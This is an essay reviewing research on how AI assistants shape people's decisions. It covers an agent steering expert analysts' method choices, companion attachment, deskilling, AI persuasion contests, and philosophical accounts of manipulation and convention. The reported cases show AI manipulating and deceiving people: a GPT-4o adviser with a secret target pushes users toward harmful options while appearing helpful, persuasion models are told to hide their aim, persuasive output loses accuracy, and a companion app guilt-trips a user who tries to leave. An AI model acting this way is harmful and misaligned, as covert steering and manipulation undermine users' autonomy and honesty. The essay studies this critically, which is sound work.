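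Each participant spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms in an invented cooperative, and then recommend expanding or ending it. They faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each decision, the researchers secretly chose at random which option the agent would favour. They told the agent to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

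In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen 2026), participants chose the option that an AI agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60 per cent of cases. When they were later asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

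The agent's effect on that recommendation is less certain. The agent was also randomly assigned to favour expanding or ending the service, and participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend the option it favoured. This difference was not statistically significant, but a trial of 50 people could easily have missed a real effect. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations using only the options the agent had favoured in the four earlier decisions, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common recommendation. So an agent may affect a conclusion mainly through the choice of method, where fewer people would think to look for its influence.

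Both options in this trial were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake by agreeing with the agent. Many participants probably had no view for it to change. Cornelißen reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77 per cent of decisions, and that in 39 per cent the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, in which the first number mentioned in a meeting tends to pull later estimates towards it. The trial did not show that an agent influences experts more than a confident colleague would.

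The trial had other limits. Participants knew the statistics but not farming, nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis, and the researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. They had also instructed the agent to take sides, although agents have leanings without such instructions. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

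The agent also seems to have made the work better. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55 per cent of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The people who worked without AI had chosen to, and may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough that the agent probably helped. An expert who knew about this trade-off could reasonably accept some influence over close decisions in return for far fewer errors.

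Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, argues that expertise offers little protection and cites research in which skilled readers of mammograms missed more of the difficult cancers when a computer helped them. In the farming trial, experience and self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. More recent results from mammogram screening are encouraging. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it.

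A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), suggests the opposite. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants with more expertise were more likely to give up some progress to break the task down and check the agent's work.

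The two results are compatible. An expert can catch the error in an invalid solution, but a reviewer who looks only for errors will approve a defensible choice of method because it contains none. The habit of asking what the other option was would have helped in the farming trial, and that habit is different from knowing the subject. People's own impressions are also a poor safeguard. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which most people still called an adviser helpful after it had covertly steered them towards worse options.

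### Attachment and dependence

The experiments on writing and analysis were brief, but some people talk to an assistant every day and come to care about it. *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on how this attachment develops, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. About 2,000 UK adults talked to an AI system over four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning that it behaved more or less as if it wanted a bond with the user. They randomly assigned participants to different versions.

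*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, describes a pattern similar to addiction, in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the strongest attachment, perhaps because people found the most extreme versions off-putting. Sharma and colleagues note that the study found no lasting benefit to people's psychological or social health.

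Wanting something more while liking it less comes closer to showing a preference shift than most of the evidence on feeds. The researchers also created the difference between the models, so the result does not merely reflect which people seek out companions. It does not settle whether the users lost some autonomy, because someone might enjoy a friend's company less after a month and still sensibly want to keep the friend. The change would matter more if people also wished they did not want the companionship, the kind of meta-preference Ashton and Franklin would ask about.

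Psychologists disagree about how to describe the bonds people form with chatbots. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when a company updates their AI companion's personality. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The grief is a reason to take dependence seriously whatever the correct diagnosis, because it means a company can change its software and take away something its users rely on.

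Even people who use an AI assistant mainly for practical work may see less of others as a result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users, 84 per cent of whom used AI mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for fourteen days became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), spent more time socialising and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

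Participants' explanations suggest that this happened because, without an assistant, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. These requests had apparently been a source of company, even if few people would think of a question about a spreadsheet that way. The effect is small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or fourteen, which could have influenced their answers. Still, it is a good example of a change that nobody chose. A person may be right to give each task to an assistant and still regret how rarely they now talk to their colleagues.

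### Losing skills, or never learning them

Help with a task can improve the result while reducing what the person learns from it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students in maths classes at a Turkish secondary school. Some practised with only their textbooks and notes, some also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a version that, instead of answers, gave hints prepared with teachers. The ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on the practice problems by 48 per cent, and the tutoring version raised them by 127 per cent. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

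Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among 52 programmers who were learning to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who coded by hand. Within the AI group, people who used the assistant to understand the code tended to do better than those who had it write everything. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who did better may already have been more eager to learn.

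Both experiments concern people who were still learning, but a Polish study examined whether experienced professionals can lose a skill they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for some patients. The share in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. Relying on AI may have made the doctors less attentive without it. But the study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload could also explain some of the fall.

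The evidence that AI can stop people learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them forget. In the school study, the result also depended on how the software helped students. Neither effect necessarily reduces autonomy. A student who has learned less maths has fewer options later, which matters for autonomy on Raz's view, but a programmer who never masters one library may not miss it.

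### When delegation serves autonomy

People often defer to doctors, hire accountants or let a spouse choose the holiday without losing control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not disempowering in itself and that a person can lose a skill without losing control. Few people can navigate by the stars, but those with GPS can still go where they want. Delegation can also help people do what they care about. Someone who struggles to write in a second language may express their own views better with an assistant, and delegating small decisions can leave more time for large ones.

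Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support for this defence. In about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This looks like an ordinary and sensible division of labour. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction.

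The farming trial shows where that division can fail. Choosing whether to measure yield per hectare or yield relative to costs partly settles what counts as success for the farms, though it looks like a choice about how to do the analysis. A person who delegates the means may therefore delegate part of the goal without noticing. To endorse a delegation, people need at least a rough idea of which choices they are delegating. Doctors are supposed to provide this by explaining the alternatives before a patient consents, but the agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

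People also need some way to find out if the delegation is going badly. Drivers can tell when GPS has taken them to the wrong town, but someone who gets poor advice about their marriage from an assistant may never learn what would have happened otherwise. As a practical test, Turner (2026) proposes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that analysts should be able to explain why the choices in a piece of work suit the question, and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives, before they put their name to it. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, similarly holds that someone who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used and whether the results can be reproduced.

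Autonomy seems to require that somebody independent can notice a failure, though this does not always have to be the person affected. Most patients could not explain their surgeon's choices, but they can get a second opinion, and a regulator can investigate complaints. Deskilling can therefore matter even when the person losing the skill does not mind. If doctors can no longer find adenomas without detection software, they are less able to tell when the software has missed one.

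The last requirement is that people can go back to doing the task themselves. Ana could probably start writing her own messages to suppliers again tomorrow, though more slowly. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and were distressed at the thought of losing access. They may have sincerely wanted this help, as Frankfurt's willing addict wants the drug, and in a crisis it may have been the best help available. But people who cannot manage without an adviser will find it hard to judge whether its advice is good.

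How much these requirements matter depends on what the person delegates. When Ana's assistant answers a supplier, the reply only needs to be accurate and polite. If she asks it to write to her sister after a quarrel, the letter is partly meant to show that she has thought about the quarrel herself, and a draft written for her can't show that, however well worded. She could still use the assistant well, for instance by deciding what she wants to apologise for and then asking whether her letter sounds defensive. But if she sends the first draft because she has no idea what she thinks, she is also leaving the assistant to judge the quarrel for her.

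To separate these cases, it would be better to tell the analysts in the farming trial about the random choices and ask whether they still stood by their decisions than to ask whether they felt in charge. Most of them felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's, so that feeling is not a reliable guide. An analyst who could defend yield per hectare against the alternative would have made the choice their own, even if the agent suggested it. One who said the other option would have been fine too might have endorsed the delegation if it was only meant to save time, but could hardly present the result as an independent expert judgement.

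## How well can AI persuade people, and when is persuasion manipulation?

Many of the analysts in the farming trial had no view for the agent to change. People more often have views about immigration or taxes. Those views should be harder to shift, but a text conversation of about 15 minutes with a current AI system shifts them more than a conversation with a professional persuader does. Most of the effect fades within months. Researchers disagree about how large the effect would be outside an experiment, and philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

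### Contests between AI and expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than the control conversation did.

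| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 championship debaters | About eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
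| AI systems | An instruction to argue with facts | About 12.9 |

The expert debaters, who included four world champions, earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results, and the best of them won £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none was higher than the AI average.

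In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for this charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control conversation, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation with AI therefore had a much smaller lasting effect than the immediate results suggested. Just after talking to the AI, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it, but many of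 them must have drifted back.

### Why the AI had the advantage

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's advantage, the researchers made the AI in one group wait about as long as a debater and write replies of about the same length. They adjusted the requested length each day to keep the average close to the debaters', because language models follow length instructions only loosely. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

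Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI normally persuades better than people because it fits more factual claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. They also rated it as understanding them less well, but this drop was only about half as large. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed attitudes more. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI had no clear advantage over people.

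But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported increase in the debaters' claims after coaching implies that they made only about five per conversation, so the restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies together. The researchers acknowledge that a long reply that arrives at once may give people less chance to think of objections. The experiment's rules also slowed the debaters, who could not paste in prepared text as a campaigner might.

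An earlier and larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also pointed to information as the main source of AI's persuasiveness. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues, giving each model one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that campaigners use did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's moral values.

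The same project tested the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to them. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons behind it, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect, and no version added more than one point. These results are much less impressive than those of the advertising studies that Burr and colleagues cited. But these models had only a few facts about each person. An assistant with a year of someone's private conversations would have far more information, and the experiment can't show how well it would use it.

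Training made more difference. The researchers built a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore produce a persuasive model without relying on a large company or being bound by its safeguards. Persuasiveness also changed between ordinary updates. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, more than the gain the researchers expected from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

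### More claims, fewer of them true

AI that persuades people by giving them information might leave them better informed if the information is true. But in the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

The researchers used a language model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers instructed the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 per cent to 62. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be false.

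Falsehoods did not seem to persuade people better than truths, so they may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 experiments, which provide better evidence, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

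People do not need to trust AI in particular to be persuaded by it. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes a study by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which a chatbot's arguments made people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories, even when they thought the chatbot was a human expert. This use is encouraging, but someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would not need people to trust AI either, and plausible evidence might be enough to persuade them.

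### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act on it seem to require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, using real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people could sign a petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

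Talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation about something non-political. The larger effect came from the later experiment, which used newer models and strategies designed to get people to act. Some asked people to plan exactly when and how they would sign, make a series of growing commitments, or imagine regretting doing nothing. The most effective strategy let the model mix the techniques freely, and raised signing by 23.7 points. Telling the model to give facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points.

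Versions of the AI that changed opinions more did not reliably get more signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other. With so few versions, the experiments could detect only a strong relationship, so a weaker one may exist. Still, the difference makes sense, because opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already supported it.

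A larger effect on behaviour may not be a larger threat to autonomy. Someone who has cared about child poverty for years and finally signs a petition may be acting more in line with what they want, which Brown calls alignment. But the same person might object if they learned how the conversation had worked. The researchers had instructed the models to hide their persuasive aim, and a person led through a series of small promises may sign to seem consistent, without considering whether the petition would help. Researchers cannot tell from the number of signatures how many people acted on their own concerns and how many signed to seem consistent.

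### Would it work outside an experiment?

Participants in these studies had agreed to read a persuader's messages and were paid for it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is much easier than getting someone's attention. Political messages have to compete with work, family and everything else on a person's phone. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter by AI would cost $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. An AI conversation costs very little, so the modest saving suggests that most of the money goes on reaching people.

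The persuaders in most of these experiments also faced no opponent. In an election, people might hear equally well-informed cases for both candidates. Views about candidates also seem harder to change than views about policies. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Simon notes that chatbots in this research, which also covered elections in Canada and Poland, still had more effect than traditional video advertisements.

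Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organisation Forethought, is more sceptical about AI's ability to persuade. Linch defines persuasion broadly to include building relationships and spreading ideologies, and guesses that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional. The experiments suggest a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world so far. Linch also doubts that a decision about a fraction of a pound reveals much about larger donations.

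Some of Linch's evidence suggests the opposite. Researchers from Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that these were more successful than about 98 per cent of users. Some used false identities, including one that posed as a trauma counsellor. The experiment was unethical, but the people in it were not survey participants. Its success suggests that ordinary studies may underestimate AI because they forbid methods that a dishonest persuader would use. But people who post on that forum have asked for counterarguments, so their attention was unusually easy to get.

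Linch's argument from visible effects is weakened by the fact that the effects of persuasion are hard to see. Someone whose opinion of a policy has changed may not know why, whereas a failed cyberattack leaves logs. Still, a campaign probably could not reproduce the experimental results simply by releasing a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is hard to get people to have long text conversations outside a paid survey.

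The argument about attention applies mainly to strangers trying to reach people, and much less to an assistant that someone already opens every day. Ana gives hers plenty of attention, and people in the 2025 experiments took seven turns on average, though they needed only two to be paid. If an assistant with millions of users favoured one side, it would already have an audience. No long-term experiment has tested whether its effects would add up. A shift of two points that lasts for months could become important if each of a hundred conversations added another, or remain trivial if they only renewed the first.

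### An adviser with a hidden aim

The political experiments mostly compared a persuader with no persuader. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared helpful advisers with harmful ones. The researchers asked 233 people to imagine situations such as buying a fitness tracker or quarrelling with a close friend. Each situation had four possible responses, one designed to be best. The others included a product with hidden subscription costs and, after a quarrel, blaming oneself for everything. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

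All three advisers used GPT-4o. The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second, manipulative adviser had a secret target among the bad options, and would earn 100 points if the user chose it, 50 if the user chose another bad option and none if the user chose the best one. The third had the same aim, plus a list of manipulation techniques from the psychological literature.

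In the financial situations, about 61 per cent of decisions shifted towards a harmful option after a conversation with the manipulative adviser. The paper gives two figures for the neutral adviser, 28.3 per cent in its results and 35.8 per cent in its abstract, but the gap is large either way. In the emotional situations, the shares were 42.3 per cent with the manipulative adviser and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. The list of techniques made almost no difference to these results. Giving a capable model a bad goal could therefore be enough for a company to produce a manipulative adviser, without help from an expert in psychology.

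Most participants still found the manipulative advisers helpful. Suspicion was highest among those who discussed money with the adviser that had the list of techniques, but only 29 per cent of them mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. This adviser's methods were often pleasant. For example, it tried to make the user feel good in nearly half of its replies about emotional problems.

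These decisions had no consequences, and the products had no brand names or reputations to check. The participants were also playing someone else, so they may have given up the best option more easily than they would with their own money. The comparison between advisers is still useful because the model and the situations were the same, so the difference in results came from the advisers' aims.

### What makes influence manipulative

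Nearly everyone would call the adviser with the secret target manipulative, but people disagree about why, and their reasons lead to different conclusions about less obvious cases. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from deception. This distinction works well for the clearest cases, but a persuader can also mislead without lying, or manipulate someone who knows exactly what is happening.

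Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides (quoted in Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*). On this definition, manipulation threatens autonomy even when it does no other damage, because people cannot consent to or resist an influence they do not know is there.

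Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives an example in which Irving, having failed to give Tonya a good reason to change her plans, makes her feel guilty about what she prefers. Tonya may see what he is doing and give in anyway, and most people would still say that he manipulated her. A defender of the hidden-influence view could classify this as a different kind of emotional pressure, but that changes the ordinary meaning of "manipulation" to save the definition. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, more cautiously treat covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation, which seems right.

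According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, Robert Noggle holds that manipulators try to make someone violate what the manipulators themselves think are the proper standards for belief, desire or emotion. Irving would do this if he exaggerated the benefits of his own plan, or if he put Tonya in a mood that made the plan seem more suitable than he thought it was. Because Noggle uses the manipulator's own standards, a person who spreads a fear they sincerely share does not count as manipulative, however baseless the fear. This is a reasonable way to distinguish people who deceive others from people who are sincerely mistaken, but it is hard to apply to software that may have no view about which fears are justified.

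Klenk argues that manipulation does not require any wish to mislead. On this view, manipulators choose a method because it will get the result they want, and do not care whether it helps the other person see the reasons for or against the choice. This fits the concern in reasons-responsive theories that people should be able to recognise good reasons. It also covers Tonya's guilt without having to explain what Irving hid. But it may cover too much. A shop that plays cheerful music because customers then spend more is also indifferent to their reasons, and few people would call every such shop a serious threat to self-government. The account works best if manipulation can be trivial, so that calling something manipulative does not settle how bad it is.

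Carroll, Chan and colleagues were looking for something that researchers could measure in an AI system, including one whose designers never meant it to manipulate anybody. They identify four marks that a definition might use:

- **Incentive.** Influencing people in a certain way would have increased the system's reward during training. An incentive does not prove that the system learned to act on it.
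- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning around the effect of its actions on some goal. This does not require consciousness, but testing for it may require access to how the system represents the world, which is hard to get.
- **Covertness.** The person does not know how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask, but people may be wrong about how the software works, and the question may itself make them suspicious.
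- **Harm.** The person is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone has to decide what would otherwise have happened.

The researchers do not claim that all four marks are necessary for manipulation. Enrolling people as organ donors by default relies on their reluctance to fill in forms, and some people consider it both manipulative and beneficial. The list doesn't show which marks matter most, but it helps people find where they disagree. For example, two people may agree that a chatbot had an incentive but disagree about whether it hid anything.

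Intent is the hardest criterion to apply because so many people contribute to an AI system's output. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several places to look for it, including the designers' aims and the product's purpose. Another option is to ask whether somebody could have foreseen the harm, as courts do in negligence cases. A company could then be responsible for manipulation it did not intend, which fits Klenk's account better than Noggle's.

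### True facts, false facts and a lonely user

Suppose Ana's town is deciding whether to install security cameras, and a company that sells them pays for a chatbot that argues for installing them. Ana is worried about burglary and asks the chatbot for advice. It gives her thirty true facts about towns where crime fell after cameras went up, but leaves out the towns where crime did not fall.

The hidden-influence account gives Ana little reason to object if the chatbot begins by naming the company and stating what the company wants. She can treat the chatbot as she would a salesman and look elsewhere for the other side. If it looks like an ordinary assistant, its purpose is hidden, and the company is exploiting her trust that it would have mentioned contrary evidence. Each of Ana's new beliefs is true, but she may become much more confident than the evidence justifies. For Noggle, the company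 manipulates her if it knows this and wants it to happen, but not if it sincerely thinks the other studies are worthless.

Klenk's account focuses on how the company chose the facts. If it used a reward model to select whichever reply would shift Ana furthest, as in the 2025 experiments, it selected replies without regard to whether they gave her good reasons. Not all one-sided advocacy seems manipulative, though. A defence lawyer argues for one side whatever the evidence, but the court knows the lawyer's role and also hears from the prosecution. Choosing true facts for one side therefore seems acceptable when the audience knows about the choice and has a realistic chance to hear the other side. Disclosure alone protects Ana less if thirty facts arrive faster than she can check them.

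Now suppose that nine of the thirty facts are false. If the company planted them, all three philosophical accounts would condemn it. More probably, someone told the chatbot to use as many facts as possible and nobody checked the result. In that case, it is hard to find anyone who intended to deceive Ana, so the accounts of Susser and his colleagues and of Noggle have trouble calling this manipulation. Klenk's account can call it manipulation because the company does not care enough whether Ana's reasons are real. Published experiments have shown that such instructions can reduce accuracy, yet the company used them without checking the chatbot's claims.

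A critic could say that this is just carelessness and that calling it manipulation adds nothing. The distinction may matter to a court, but it matters less to Ana's autonomy. Her reasoning may have been good, but she would still fail Graff's condition that people be able to act on considerations that really count in favour of what they do. Asking people to think more critically would not help much, because people in the experiments could seldom tell which persuaders were making things up.

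Emotional appeals need a different test because they can be manipulative without containing a checkable falsehood. Suppose Tomas, a pensioner who lives alone, talks to a companion app every evening. When he starts to cancel his subscription, the app replies that it will miss him and had thought they were friends. The appeal is open, and he may even suspect that the company wrote it to keep his money. But he probably does not know that the company tested ten such messages and kept the one that stopped the most people from leaving. An advocate of the hidden-influence view can object to that undisclosed testing, but the objection would be weaker if the app explained the testing to Tomas and he stayed anyway.

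Noggle's account better explains why the message is wrong. Guilt is appropriate when a person is letting somebody down. If the company does not believe that the app will miss Tomas, it is trying to make him feel guilt that it considers inappropriate. Klenk would reach the same verdict based on how the company chose the message. Of the four marks on the list, the incentive is obvious, but harm is uncertain because Tomas might have spent the evening with friends or alone. Even if he would have been lonelier without the app, the company used his loneliness instead of giving him a reason to stay.

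The app could have appealed to the same loneliness without manipulating Tomas, by reminding him that his sister had asked him to ring. That message might move him just as much, but his feelings would be a response to something true and would give him a good reason to call her. A company that rewarded its app only for keeping him in the conversation would have no reason to prefer that message, and might well train the app to avoid it.

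## Why do people's choices depend on what others are expected to do?

Software can also change what people do by changing what they expect of others, without persuading them of anything about the choice itself. Ana writes long messages because of what she expects of her colleagues, and she might go back to writing two lines tomorrow if those expectations changed. Philosophers and economists have worked out when a practice like this lasts, when it collapses, and whether it is likely to be the one people would have chosen.

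### What makes a practice a convention

People can share a practice without ever having agreed to it. Language must have begun this way because, as Bertrand Russell observed, people who could not yet speak could hardly have met to decide what to call a cow (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). David Hume had earlier given the example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without promising each other anything. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's idea into a precise definition using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

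Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people benefit if their actions fit together and there is more than one way to make them fit. Two friends who want to have dinner together may not care which of two restaurants they go to, as long as they both go to the same one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the definition, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if:

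1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone follow it, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is an incompatible regularity that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one followed that one instead.

Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions. Driving on the right meets all five conditions. The fourth explains why the convention lasts, since a driver who switched to the left alone would soon hit someone. It also makes the convention an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing only their own choice. The fifth makes the convention arbitrary, because driving on the left would have worked too.

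Lewis also requires these facts to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Nobody thinks through an endless series, but Lewis was mainly describing what people have reason to believe. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, argue that game theorists later adopted a different version of common knowledge and overlooked some of the best features of Lewis's.

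Telling a group something can affect people's choices differently from telling each person privately, because it creates common knowledge. Suppose Ana's manager emails each employee separately to say that everyone in the office would prefer short messages. Ana now knows what her colleagues want, but she doesn't know that they received the same email, so she may still expect them to write at length and to be offended if she doesn't. If the manager says it at a meeting, everyone hears it and sees everyone else hear it, so Ana has less reason to expect this.

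People also need a way to settle on one convention when several would work. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Lewis thought that a convention starts through chance, agreement or a focal point, and that precedent then makes it stand out more and more.

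The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that the fact that an option stands out gives me no reason to choose it unless I can assume other people will choose it too. She is right that something has to connect what people notice with what they expect of others. Experience can provide that connection, since people who have met at the station before will expect to meet there again. A default setting could also do so if everyone knows that everyone else has seen it, even when whoever chose it gave it little thought.

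### A game that expectations decide

A small game shows how a person's best choice can depend entirely on what they expect others to do. Suppose Ana and a colleague at work can each write short messages or long ones. If both write short messages, each gets a payoff of 3, because they save time. If both write long messages, each gets 2. If one writes short messages and the other writes long ones, each gets 0, because one feels slighted and the other has misjudged the exchange.

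| | Colleague writes short messages (A) | Colleague writes long messages (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana writes short messages (A) | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ana writes long messages (B) | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, although everyone would be better off with short messages. If Ana deals with colleagues at random and expects a share p of them to write short messages, her average payoffs are:

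- short messages: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- long messages: 0 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 2p

Short messages are better for her when 3p > 2 − 2p, which means when p is more than 2/5.

Suppose everyone in an office writes long messages and expects only 10 per cent of colleagues to write short ones. A short message would earn 0.3 on average and a long one 1.8, so nobody changes. Then the assistant they all use displays a false notice that half the office now writes short messages. If they believe it, they will expect 1.5 from a short message and 1 from a long one, so they will all switch. Once everyone writes short messages, nobody has a reason to go back, even though the notice was false.

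Nobody's preferences have changed, because every number in the table is the same as before. But someone who saw only the messages might conclude that people in the office had come to prefer shorter ones.

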